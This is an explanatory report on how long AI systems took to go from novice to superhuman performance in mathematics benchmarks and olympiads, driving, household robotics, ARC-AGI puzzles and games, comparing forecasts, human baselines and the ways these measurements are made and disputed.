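| 6.9% | Best model, 2021 |
| 40% | Computer science PhD student who does not especially like mathematics |
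| 50.3% | Google's Minerva, June 2022 |
| 65% | Student with no strong feelings about mathematics |
| 69.6% | A version of GPT-4 trained further on worked solutions, by June 2023 |
| 70% and 75% | Two students who like mathematics |
| 90% | Three-time olympiad gold medallist, and a student who had qualified several times for the US olympiad |
| 94.8% | Best model by the end of 2024 |

The human scores are rough. Each student answered only 20 problems, so one answer is worth five points, and a student who got 18 right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The medallist's two mistakes were arithmetic slips, so with more time the score might well have been 100%. The last model in the table had therefore beaten a very strong young mathematician who was short of time.

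In 2021, scores on the MATH benchmark rose so slowly with model size that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (adjustable numbers) to score 40%, roughly 6 × 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 had. They concluded that the field needed better methods.

Minerva passed 40% a year later with 540 billion parameters. Google started from a general language model that scored 8.8% on MATH and trained it further on web pages and scientific papers with their formulas intact, which raised the score to 33.6%. Having Minerva write 64 solutions to each problem and submit the most common final answer raised it to 50.3% (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*). This worked because correct solutions agree with each other more often than wrong ones do, as was also true of AlphaCode's programs.

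Minerva also wrote out its steps before answering. When the MATH team tried this in 2021, it lowered scores, so that year's results gave no indication that it would soon become one of the most important techniques.

### Forecasts that fell short

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, who helped create MATH, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on it at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. They expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high.

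Google released Minerva's result on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast fell due. The forecasters had expected a gain of about 6 points in the first year. The actual gain was 43 points, which was outside their 90% range and took the score almost to the level they had predicted for 2025. A second group, which Steinhardt chose for its track record and paid well, had put the chance of a score above 50% by 2026 at only about one in four.

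Forecasts improved once Minerva was public. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt reports that the 69.6% score from June 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of a forecast he had registered in July 2022. The forecast's accuracy depended partly on its rules, which excluded calculators and certain training data. The same research also reported a score about ten points higher, which did not count because the model had trained on disallowed data. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked Metaculus forecasters to predict the best score at the start of 2025, and resolved at 94.8%.

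In 2021, the forecasters erred mainly by extending a slow trend in model size when nobody had yet tried training a large model heavily on mathematics. Models went from scoring just above the PhD student on MATH to scoring above the medallist in about two and a half years.

### Olympiad proofs by two routes

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has run since 1959. Each country sends up to six students under 20, who sit two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and about 8% of contestants win gold.

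| Year | AI systems | Score | Contestants with 42 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 1 of 609 |
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think; an experimental OpenAI model | 35 each | 5 of 630 |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0; Huawei's Celia | 42 each | 7 of 666 |

The 2024 systems used formal proof. Lean is a language in which people or programs can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a student can write 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), but a Lean proof must also name the rule that permits the rewriting or call a procedure that finds it. Lean's checking gives certainty, since nobody has to judge whether a gap is harmless. But few people write such proofs, so AI systems have few examples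 to learn from.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains how AlphaProof made its own training material:

1. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each one, step by step, much as AlphaZero searches for moves in chess.
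3. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, training made the model more likely to take similar steps.
4. During the contest, AlphaProof made up variations on each problem and trained on those until it solved the original.

Lean checks whether AlphaProof's proofs are correct, giving it a definitive result just as the rules of the game do for AlphaZero. AlphaGeometry 2 used a language model to suggest extra points to draw in a figure and a separate program to derive the consequences. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds.

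Together the two systems solved four problems, including one that only five contestants managed, and fell one point short of gold. They failed on both combinatorics problems. They also had easier conditions than the students. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, so the systems would have scored lower under the contest's time limit.

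In 2025 Google switched to a model that read the official problems and wrote its proofs in English within the time limit, exploring several lines of reasoning in parallel (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Google had trained it with reinforcement learning, like the reasoning models that do well in programming contests, and had given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about olympiad problems. OpenAI's model also scored 35 points. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad* reports that 67 contestants earned gold-medal scores that year.

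Plain-language proofs don't have to be translated into a formal language, and a model can learn from everything mathematicians have written. But a fluent argument can hide a false step, so someone has to check it. *Aristotle* (2025), a system from the company Harmonic, also reached a gold-medal score that summer using formal proofs. It plans a proof informally, breaks it into smaller claims and proves those in Lean. It solved five of the six problems but took days.

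The rise from 28 to 35 is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because the exam's difficulty changes every year. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* notes that the five problems solved in 2025 were easy to medium by olympiad standards, and that Deep Think had already solved a harder problem from the US olympiad. The change of method matters more than the seven extra points, because the 2025 systems worked without the human translators and extra days that earlier systems needed.

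Ordinary users could not yet get such results. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released contests so the questions cannot be in their training data, found that the best public models outperformed the top 1% of human participants across its contests but scored under 40% on the 2025 IMO. A year later, Deedy Das of the investment firm Menlo Ventures gave the 2026 problems to four AI models and reported that each scored the full 42 points. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-agent company Cline, reports 42 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 41 for Claude Fable 5, and 30 for a small DeepSeek model that cost 12 cents to run. The human median was 16.

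Das gave China's Kimi K3 full marks (42), while Cline gave it 35. That seven-point difference is as large as the whole gain between 2024 and 2025, so an unofficial score should carry a wide margin of error. The best systems have reached the olympiad's maximum score, but so did seven students, and the exam cannot show whether any system is better than they are.

### Which results the olympiad graded

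In 2024, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, chair of that year's problem selection committee, graded the proofs. They used the olympiad's marking rules but worked outside the contest's usual grading process.

The 2025 results caused an argument. Google announced that the olympiad's coordinators, who mark the students' work, had "officially graded and certified" its solutions, and the IMO's president confirmed its score of 35 points. According to The Express Tribune, 2025 was the first year the organisers worked officially with AI developers. OpenAI, which announced its result first, had three former medallists mark its proofs.

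One of the olympiad's graders called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" in the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025). *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. In normal marking, coordinators follow a confidential scheme, hear from each team's leader and compare notes so that every student loses the same number of points for the same gap.

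This dispute casts little doubt on the 35 points, since both companies published their proofs and anyone can check them, but it does affect the comparison with students. Google noted in its announcement that the olympiad had not validated the system or the process behind the answers. The mathematician Emily Riehl writes in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that models often produce many solutions and submit the one they judge best. A student team that could do the same would also score higher.

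RedNote, a Chinese social media company, got its 42 points under clearer rules. According to an AFP report in The Standard, developers received the 2026 problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit their solutions to the organisers for grading within a time limit. RedNote also barred human intervention during its run. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that the model is the smallest of its family. But RedNote had built a program around it that generated proofs repeatedly and used tools to evaluate and improve them, according to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026). Huawei announced its perfect score for Celia in the same week.

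### From contests to open problems

A gifted teenager can solve an olympiad problem in an afternoon, while a research problem can take nine years. In 2025 Riehl argued that this makes olympiads a poor guide to research, and found that chatbots were usually right on standard topics but subtly wrong at the frontier of Riehl's own field. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled arriving at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and being "in no position to help" the research mathematicians there.

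Machines crossed that gap much faster than people usually do. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, two systems that write Lean proofs, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates on which the typical entrant scores close to zero. AxiomProver and Aristotle had also produced Lean proofs for some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

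In September 2026 OpenAI published a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a solution can blow up, meaning that a quantity such as the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, one of which is about whether this can happen.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is another of the seven. He had worked on it with the company's model Claude for about six weeks. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the first release as some 17 million lines of Lean in 175,000 files, with no conventional paper. It was too long for anyone to read, but a computer could check it. The organisations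 that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof the next day, and others soon cut it to about 76,000 lines.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979, that some easily described polynomials cannot be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. The only thing Lean cannot check is whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the informal one. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean community confirmed that the statement matched a version it had already vetted. For its proof of Valiant's conjecture, Anthropic wrote that the match "was judged only by AI readers". People can still check the match themselves, because reading a statement of a few lines is a far smaller job than reading a proof.

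In December, djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. No earlier year had more than four, so the recent annual rate is about 16 times the old record.

### Proving and asking

The philosopher Toby Ord points out that proving a statement is a different skill from asking a good question. Attempts to answer Bernhard Riemann's question have shaped number theory for more than 150 years.

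The record of 2026 fits Ord's distinction well. Riemann and Valiant posed the two conjectures that AI systems helped to prove in November. Every entry on djbinder's list is a question that people had already asked and often written about, so the list cannot measure the ability to ask new ones. VentureBeat concludes that people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. When the physicist Nathaniel Craig worked with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a mathematical definition of the theory of elementary particles, he contributed a strategy and the model led the detailed proof work.

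On the other hand, a long proof consists largely of smaller questions. The prover has to guess which intermediate claims are true, useful and within reach, as Aristotle does when it breaks a problem up. AlphaProof made up its own variations on contest problems and learned from them. In remarks quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Alpöge described guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

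These examples show that machines can ask questions that serve a goal somebody has already set. Choosing the goal is harder to test. Unlike the correctness of a proof, the worth of a question may take decades to become clear, and no benchmark or human baseline exists for it. The evidence from proofs therefore doesn't show whether AI is weak at asking questions or better than anyone has noticed.

### Who counts as the top human?

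On an exam, the top human is the person with the highest score, but on an open problem the highest human score is zero because nobody has solved it. A program that settles an obscure Erdős problem has done something no person did, but perhaps only because few people tried. Settling the Riemann hypothesis would be much stronger evidence of superhuman ability, since many of the best mathematicians of the past century and a half have tried and failed.

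The comparison is uneven in the other direction too. Alpöge and Claude could draw on everything those mathematicians had learned, and a company's computers can work on many problems at once. Successes also get published more often than failures, so nobody outside the companies knows how many problems their systems attempted.

A fairer comparison is the rate at which important problems are solved. By djbinder's count, the whole mathematics profession solved four in its best year. AI systems working with mathematicians have far exceeded that rate, so together they are superhuman at proving conjectures people have already stated. The count does not separately measure AI systems working alone.

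## Driving, household robots and abstract puzzles: years below ordinary people

Most adults can drive a car, clean up a kitchen and work out the rule behind a simple picture puzzle. Machines failed at all three for years while overtaking experts in other domains. Researchers call such uneven abilities jagged. In one example from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, even though another model had already won olympiad gold.

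### Driving

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a 142-mile race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best entry got stuck after about seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005. In 2007 six finished a 60-mile course on the streets of a former air force base, where they had to obey traffic rules and share the road with other cars. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo.

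This rapid progress led to confident forecasts. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in ride services by 2021, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. All three were wrong. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in October 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix, 13 years after the last DARPA race.

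Rare events caused most of the delay. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. A car that made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles would have a 99% chance of completing a 100-mile trip without one, but if every such mistake injured someone, it would have about 26 times as many injury crashes per mile as a human driver. Engineers can quickly fix the mistakes that happen every day. The situations that cause the rest are all different, and each is so rare that a test fleet may encounter it once or never. A person who has never seen a mattress on the road can usually work out what to do about it.

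Measuring safety also takes many miles. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a driver. With so few collisions, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per million miles. By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles, which allows a much better comparison.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
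|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, whoever was at fault, where human drivers would have been in about 1,020. The smallest improvement was in rear-end collisions, with 48% fewer than human drivers would have had, while collisions at junctions were 96% fewer.

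The analysis is Waymo's own, and one step in it favours the company. Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of crashes that police reports miss. Without that correction the reduction would still be about 74%. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, also found a reduction. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only the 64 crashes that a human driver would probably have had to report. In that study, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers overall but more often in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo opened its public service in Austin only in 2025, so the figure for that city probably rests on few miles.

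Waymo is therefore safer than the average driver, but that average includes drunk, tired and newly licensed drivers. Neither study compares Waymo with the best drivers, so the evidence does not show superhuman driving. Stanford HAI also notes that driverless services mostly run in places with good weather and that people off-site can take over when necessary.

Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. In November 2026, according to Fortune, several of its cars drove into a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Almost any licensed driver would know to stay behind the patrol cars. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It had also issued two safety recalls by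 the end of the month, and Carscoops reported that one of them still had no fix. Driverless cars have caught up with people on ordinary city streets in the places Waymo serves, but they still fail in unusual situations.

### Household robots

The best-known figure for household robots is the 12% success rate in Stanford's report. Stanford HAI publicised it as the share of "real household tasks like folding clothing or washing dishes" that robots can do. The figure matches the winning score in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which took place entirely in simulated homes.

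The tasks in that contest come from surveys asking people which chores they wanted robots to do. A simulated robot has to find objects around the house and handle them with both arms, often for several minutes. The winning program completed 12.4% of its attempts, or 26% with partial credit for unfinished chores. Its makers, Robot Learning Collective, found that it had almost solved some tasks but failed others in all ten trials. The demonstrations it learned from contained no examples of recovering from an error, such as dropping an object. Margondai and colleagues chart the 12% against a human score of 100%, but the human score is assumed because the tasks are everyday ones.

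Small failure rates compound over long chores. On RLBench, a set of 18 short simulated tasks such as stacking objects, the best method succeeds 89.4% of the time. A robot that could not correct its mistakes would complete a chore of 20 steps of that difficulty only about 11% of the time (0.894²⁰).

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed what physical robots could do in February 2026. Physical Intelligence's robots folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success and harder items such as jeans with 75%. A DYNA Robotics robot had folded more than 200,000 towels for laundry customers in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. No robot had cleaned a whole kitchen, and in the best cooking demonstrations people had peeled and cut the ingredients first. Robots typically took two to ten times as long as a person, though this matters less if nobody has to watch them.

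The main obstacle was transfer, or handling new objects and places without retraining. Most demonstrations showed a robot doing one task in the setting where it had learned it. One exception was a Physical Intelligence model that learned from data collected in about 104 homes and could tidy bedrooms it had never seen, though often not on the first try. Warehouse owners avoid the problem by arranging the building around the robot, and robots there pick up varied items with over 99% reliability.

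The roboticist Hans Moravec described the general pattern in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level at draughts or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and underestimate how much work their brains are doing. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard only because people are not very good at it.

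Evolution explains why people find these skills easy, but not which ones machines acquire first. Recognising objects is also an ancient skill, yet neural networks caught up with people on ImageNet within a few years once they had over a million labelled photographs. A shortage of data explains the robots' delay better than evolution does. Language models learn from billions of pages that people wrote for other reasons, whereas each example of physical action needs a robot or a detailed simulation to produce it. Entrants in Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) received 20,000 demonstrations by people steering simulated robots, totalling 1,950 hours, or about one person's working year.

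Handling objects also requires more precision than moving around. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. That helps explain why delivery robots and driverless cars reached paying customers first. In homes, progress has resumed on only a few chores, and mostly in demonstrations.

### Abstract puzzles

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output. The solver must work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input and get every cell right. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old ones helps little.

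In the small example below, each digit is a colour, 0 is an empty cell, and slashes separate the rows from top to bottom.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 030 / 000 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 030 |
| Second example | 400 / 003 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 403 |
| Test | 070 / 500 / 006 | ? |

The first example fits several rules, such as turning the grid upside down or moving coloured cells down two rows. The second example rules out both, because the 4 moves down two rows and the 3 moves down one. The coloured cells must fall to the bottom, so the answer is 000 / 000 / 576. Real puzzles are larger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, and often combine several rules.

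Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, have published two successors. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) uses the same format with harder rules. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal by trying things. The later scores below come mainly from ARC Prize's leaderboard.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
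| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2020 | Winner of the first contest | about 20% |
| | Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | December 2024 | Early version of o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times the computing |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
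| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% on an adapted setup |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% on an adapted setup |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. At least two untrained members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which is why humans are often said to score 100%. But Margondai and colleagues note that only 62% of the 13,405 recorded attempts succeeded, with a median time of 2.2 minutes. Machines therefore passed the typical person on ARC-AGI-2 between December 2025 and June 2026. The Margondai paper, from July 2026, still lists these puzzles among people's lasting strengths.

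Cost has fallen too. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, while the best entry in its contest for cheap, openly published programs scored 24% at $0.20. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the contest a year later with 91.25%, using a program that runs without an internet connection.

ARC-AGI-3's scores measure efficiency as well as success. According to a critic quoted on Hacker News, the score on each level depends on the human baseline's number of actions divided by the player's, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%. Models that scored below 1% in the spring of 2026 may therefore have solved more than 1% of the levels. The critic also objected that the human "100%" only means that people can solve every game, and that the baseline at launch was the second-best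 first-time player, not an average one.

A later comparison, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, used ordinary people as the baseline. ARC Prize had paid about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, to play the games, and the baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the players who finished it. On the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote compact notes on each game's objects and rules and planned its moves from them.

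The two setups differ in what the model remembers. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write and loses its reasoning after each move. The adapted setup preserves the reasoning and summarises older material when it gets too long. The dispute began in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard setup and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the test was handicapping the model. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a uniform setup makes comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

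The adapted setup allows a better comparison with people, because human players remember why they made their last move. People are much cheaper, though. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough for ARC Prize to pay for more than a thousand human attempts at a game, bonuses included.

### Does a long stall predict a slow crossing?

On ARC-AGI-1, language models gained five percentage points in four years and then about 70 within months. Go programs and speech recognition also improved slowly for a long time and then quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet guessed that models would saturate it in about a year. A Hacker News comment quotes him as saying that Astra did so in half that time.

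Driving, by contrast, progressed quickly at first, going from seven miles of desert to city streets in three years, and then stalled. Neither a long stall nor a quick start reliably predicted how long the rest would take.

The ARC record probably exaggerates how suddenly abilities appear. Its designers choose puzzles that current models fail, so each new version starts near zero, and developers then have a reason to train for it. Chollet had made his forecast depend on how much they trained for it. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, expects the same system to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

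Household robots could follow either pattern. Homes, like roads, present endless odd situations, and practice with real objects is slow, which suggests a long wait between good demonstrations and dependable service. But a badly folded shirt does far less harm than a car crash. Rivière and Denain think that folding laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would be enough to open a large consumer market, though that standard would be far too low for a driverless car.

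## How long the crossings took and what made them fast or slow

The table lists the crossings with the clearest dates. Training time is for the system that reached the end marker, and a dash means there is no firm figure. Programmers wrote the draughts and chess programs by hand, so those rows have no training time.

| Skill | Start | End | Years | Training time | Lead over the best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
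| Draughts | Beat novices, about 1956 | Chinook's title, 1994 | 38 | None | Perfect play in 2007 |
| Chess | Rated about 800, 1957 | Rybka's rating, 2006 | 49 | None | About 680 points by 2020 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Win over Ke Jie, 2017 | Over 30 | — | AlphaGo Zero beat that winner 89–11 |
| Limit hold'em poker | Above average, 1997 | Cepheus, 2015 | 18 | 68 days | Almost perfect play |
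| StarCraft | Beat novices, 1998 | Win over a top professional, 2018 | 20 | 14 days | Best human not passed |
| Dota 2, restricted | Random play, June 2018 | Win over the champions, April 2019 | 0.8 | 180 days | — |
| Stratego | Amateur, 2022 | Win over a four-time champion, 2025 | 3 | 7 days | About 300 points, from 20 games |
| ImageNet photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 | — | About 1 point of accuracy in 2022 |
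| Programming contests | Middle of the field, December 2021 | First place in live rounds, March 2026 | Just over 4 | — | 8,300 points to 4,300 in one final |
| MATH problems | PhD student, 2022 | Olympiad medallist, 2024 | 2.5 | — | 5 points, near the maximum |
| GPQA science questions | Well below experts, 2023 | Above experts, 2024 | 1 | — | Best human unknown |

Protein structure prediction is missing because there is no scale of human skill to measure it against. Driving and household work are missing because no machine has passed the best people at either.

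Much of the apparent drop in crossing times, from about 40 years in the oldest rows to one in the newest, comes from the choice of start marker. The four crossings measured from a program that beat or matched novices took between 20 and 49 years. Most of the short crossings are measured from a program that could already match practised people. The chess crossing is also shorter if measured from a later start. Hsu (1999) recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, won a prize for grandmaster-level play in 1988. Deep Blue beat Kasparov nine years later.

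Dota 2 is an exception. OpenAI's system started from random play and beat the world champions within ten months, though in a simplified version of the game.

### Earlier collections of crossing times

AI Impacts published its own set of crossing times in October 2020. It divided the history of each skill into three stretches.

| Skill | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to top level | Further progress by 2020 |
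|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Under 10 years | About 38 years | 13 years, to the solution |
| Chess | About 0 | About 49 | At least 14 |
| Go | Under 19 | Over 30 | At least 3 |
| StarCraft | About 0 | About 20, to high professional level | At least 2 |
| ImageNet photographs | At least 14 | 3 | At least 5 |

In chess and StarCraft, programs played like beginners almost as soon as they could play at all, then took decades to reach the top. AI Impacts found the opposite pattern in classifying photographs, where programs took at least 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one. This is probably because someone who has never studied the ImageNet categories has still spent a lifetime looking at objects, and mostly just doesn't know names such as those of dog breeds. A new Go player has no such head start, so the three years cover much less of what people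 learn than the decades in games do.

Some of these durations fit their dates poorly, including the same project's figure for diabetic retinopathy. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives about ten years for the last step to expert level, but the page's own dates run from 1996 to 2016. The 1996 program caught 88% of diseased eyes and correctly cleared 84% of healthy ones, while the average ophthalmologist caught 82% and cleared 95%. Google's 2016 network caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. The ten-year figure is right only if counted from a 2007 program, which did worse than the 1996 one on both measures, though on different photographs.

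In *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, Asher Ellis asked AI Impacts' question about five tasks but changed it partway through. For some tasks, researchers had tested programs only against experts, so there was no way to date when programs reached the beginner or average level. For others, machines differed from people more in kind than in degree. Ellis described the errors that machines and people make instead.

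The durations Ellis worked out depend heavily on the markers chosen for the start and end. From the ImageNet contest, Ellis counts four years, from 2013 to 2017, for programs to go from twice the human error rate to half of it. AI Impacts gets three years from the same contest. For summarising text, Ellis counts 14 years from beginner to average, but the early programs copied out key sentences and the later ones wrote their own, so the figure covers two different tasks.

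Ellis also found an earlier starting point for poker, Mike Caro's program ORAC. It reportedly beat professionals in private tests in 1983, then mostly lost to champions at the 1984 World Series of Poker. Nobody documented its strength properly. If it was better than a novice, as Ellis thinks, the crossing in limit hold'em took about 32 years, from ORAC to Cepheus, not the 18 in the table.

Margondai and colleagues' figure of one to two years for recent expert tests doesn't contradict AI Impacts' figure of decades, because the two measure different distances. The shorter figure covers the progress from models well below experts, but already far above beginners, to the expert average. It also rests on few independently checked results. Margondai and colleagues count Google's 2025 olympiad score as externally certified and GPQA as audited, but AI companies reported most of the other results.

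Their review also covers GDPval, a test that models had nearly passed. OpenAI had professionals write 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations and grade the results without knowing who had produced them. The best model of 2025 matched or beat the human experts on just under half of the tasks, about three times the share for the previous year's models.

### People on the models' scale

Each human baseline applies to one test, so it is hard to say when models passed "experts" in general. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind built a common scale for models, called a Rosetta Stone. Their method infers one capability number for each model and one difficulty number for each benchmark, much as the Elo method infers ratings from game results. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a French group, added people to the data as if they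 were models.

| Group | Capability | When models passed it | Human scores used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | December 2022 | 3 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 | 4 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 | 3 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | — | 2 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) | 2 |

The projection assumes that models keep gaining about 0.8 units a year, the rate they had shown so far. At that rate, the two units remaining after May 2025 would take about two and a half years. The lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028, which accounts for uncertainty in the models' progress but not in the top performer's position.

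That position is the weak point. It is based on two scores, the olympiad medallist's 90% on MATH and a top player's 90% on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. The best models had passed the medallist's score by the end of 2024. They were far below 4.53 when they did, so the GeoBench score is probably why the mark is so high.

The lab's trend line projects that the best models will reach about 3.8 in December 2026, between a committee of experts and the top performer. AI is already further along in programming and competition mathematics. In 2026 an OpenAI system beat twelve of the world's best programmers, and AI systems earned full marks at the mathematical olympiad. But the best forecasting bots are only about level with professionals, and nobody has compared AI with the best diagnosticians. The projected date is therefore too late for programming and competition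 mathematics and untested for other skills.

The lower human baselines have problems too. Skilled generalists scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, less than they would be expected to get by guessing. The subset consists of questions that experts answered correctly and most people outside the field got wrong, which widens the gap between the two groups' scores.

The lab also removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and several tests of common sense, because people found them easy and models found them hard. With all 38 included, the average person ranked above the domain expert. Crowd workers had taken the common-sense tests and experts mostly had not, so the method credited the crowd workers with solving problems that were hard for machines. A single scale for people and models works only on the technical tests, where both find the same things difficult.

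### Decades, hours and processors

LLRX's *1500 Years Versus 4 Hours* (2025) says AlphaZero learned more about chess in four hours than people had in 1,500 years. This compares one program's training time with human progress in calendar time. In calendar time, machines took 49 years to get from the first beginner-level program to Rybka, and 60 years to AlphaZero.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. Some outlets, such as ZME Science, reported that it won its 100-game match after those four hours, but the version that played the match had trained for nine. Stockfish was already hundreds of rating points above any person, so AlphaZero must have passed the best human in less than four hours.

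However, those four hours included a great deal of practice. About 5,000 specialised chips ran roughly 20 million training games. That took 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip. A person playing ten games a day would need over 5,000 years to play as many.

Calendar time, training time and training compute answer different questions:

- Calendar time measures how long a field took to find methods that work, and so how much warning people had.
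- Training time measures how quickly someone who knows the method can produce another system.
- Training compute determines what that costs and who can afford it.

The length of a short final run does not include the time spent on the research that made it possible. Hsu designed the move generator used in a series of machines, from ChipTest in 1986 through two versions of Deep Thought. IBM then spent three years designing a new chip for Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov and revised it heavily for the second. AlphaZero similarly reused a search method from 2006 and a training loop that DeepMind had developed over several versions of AlphaGo.

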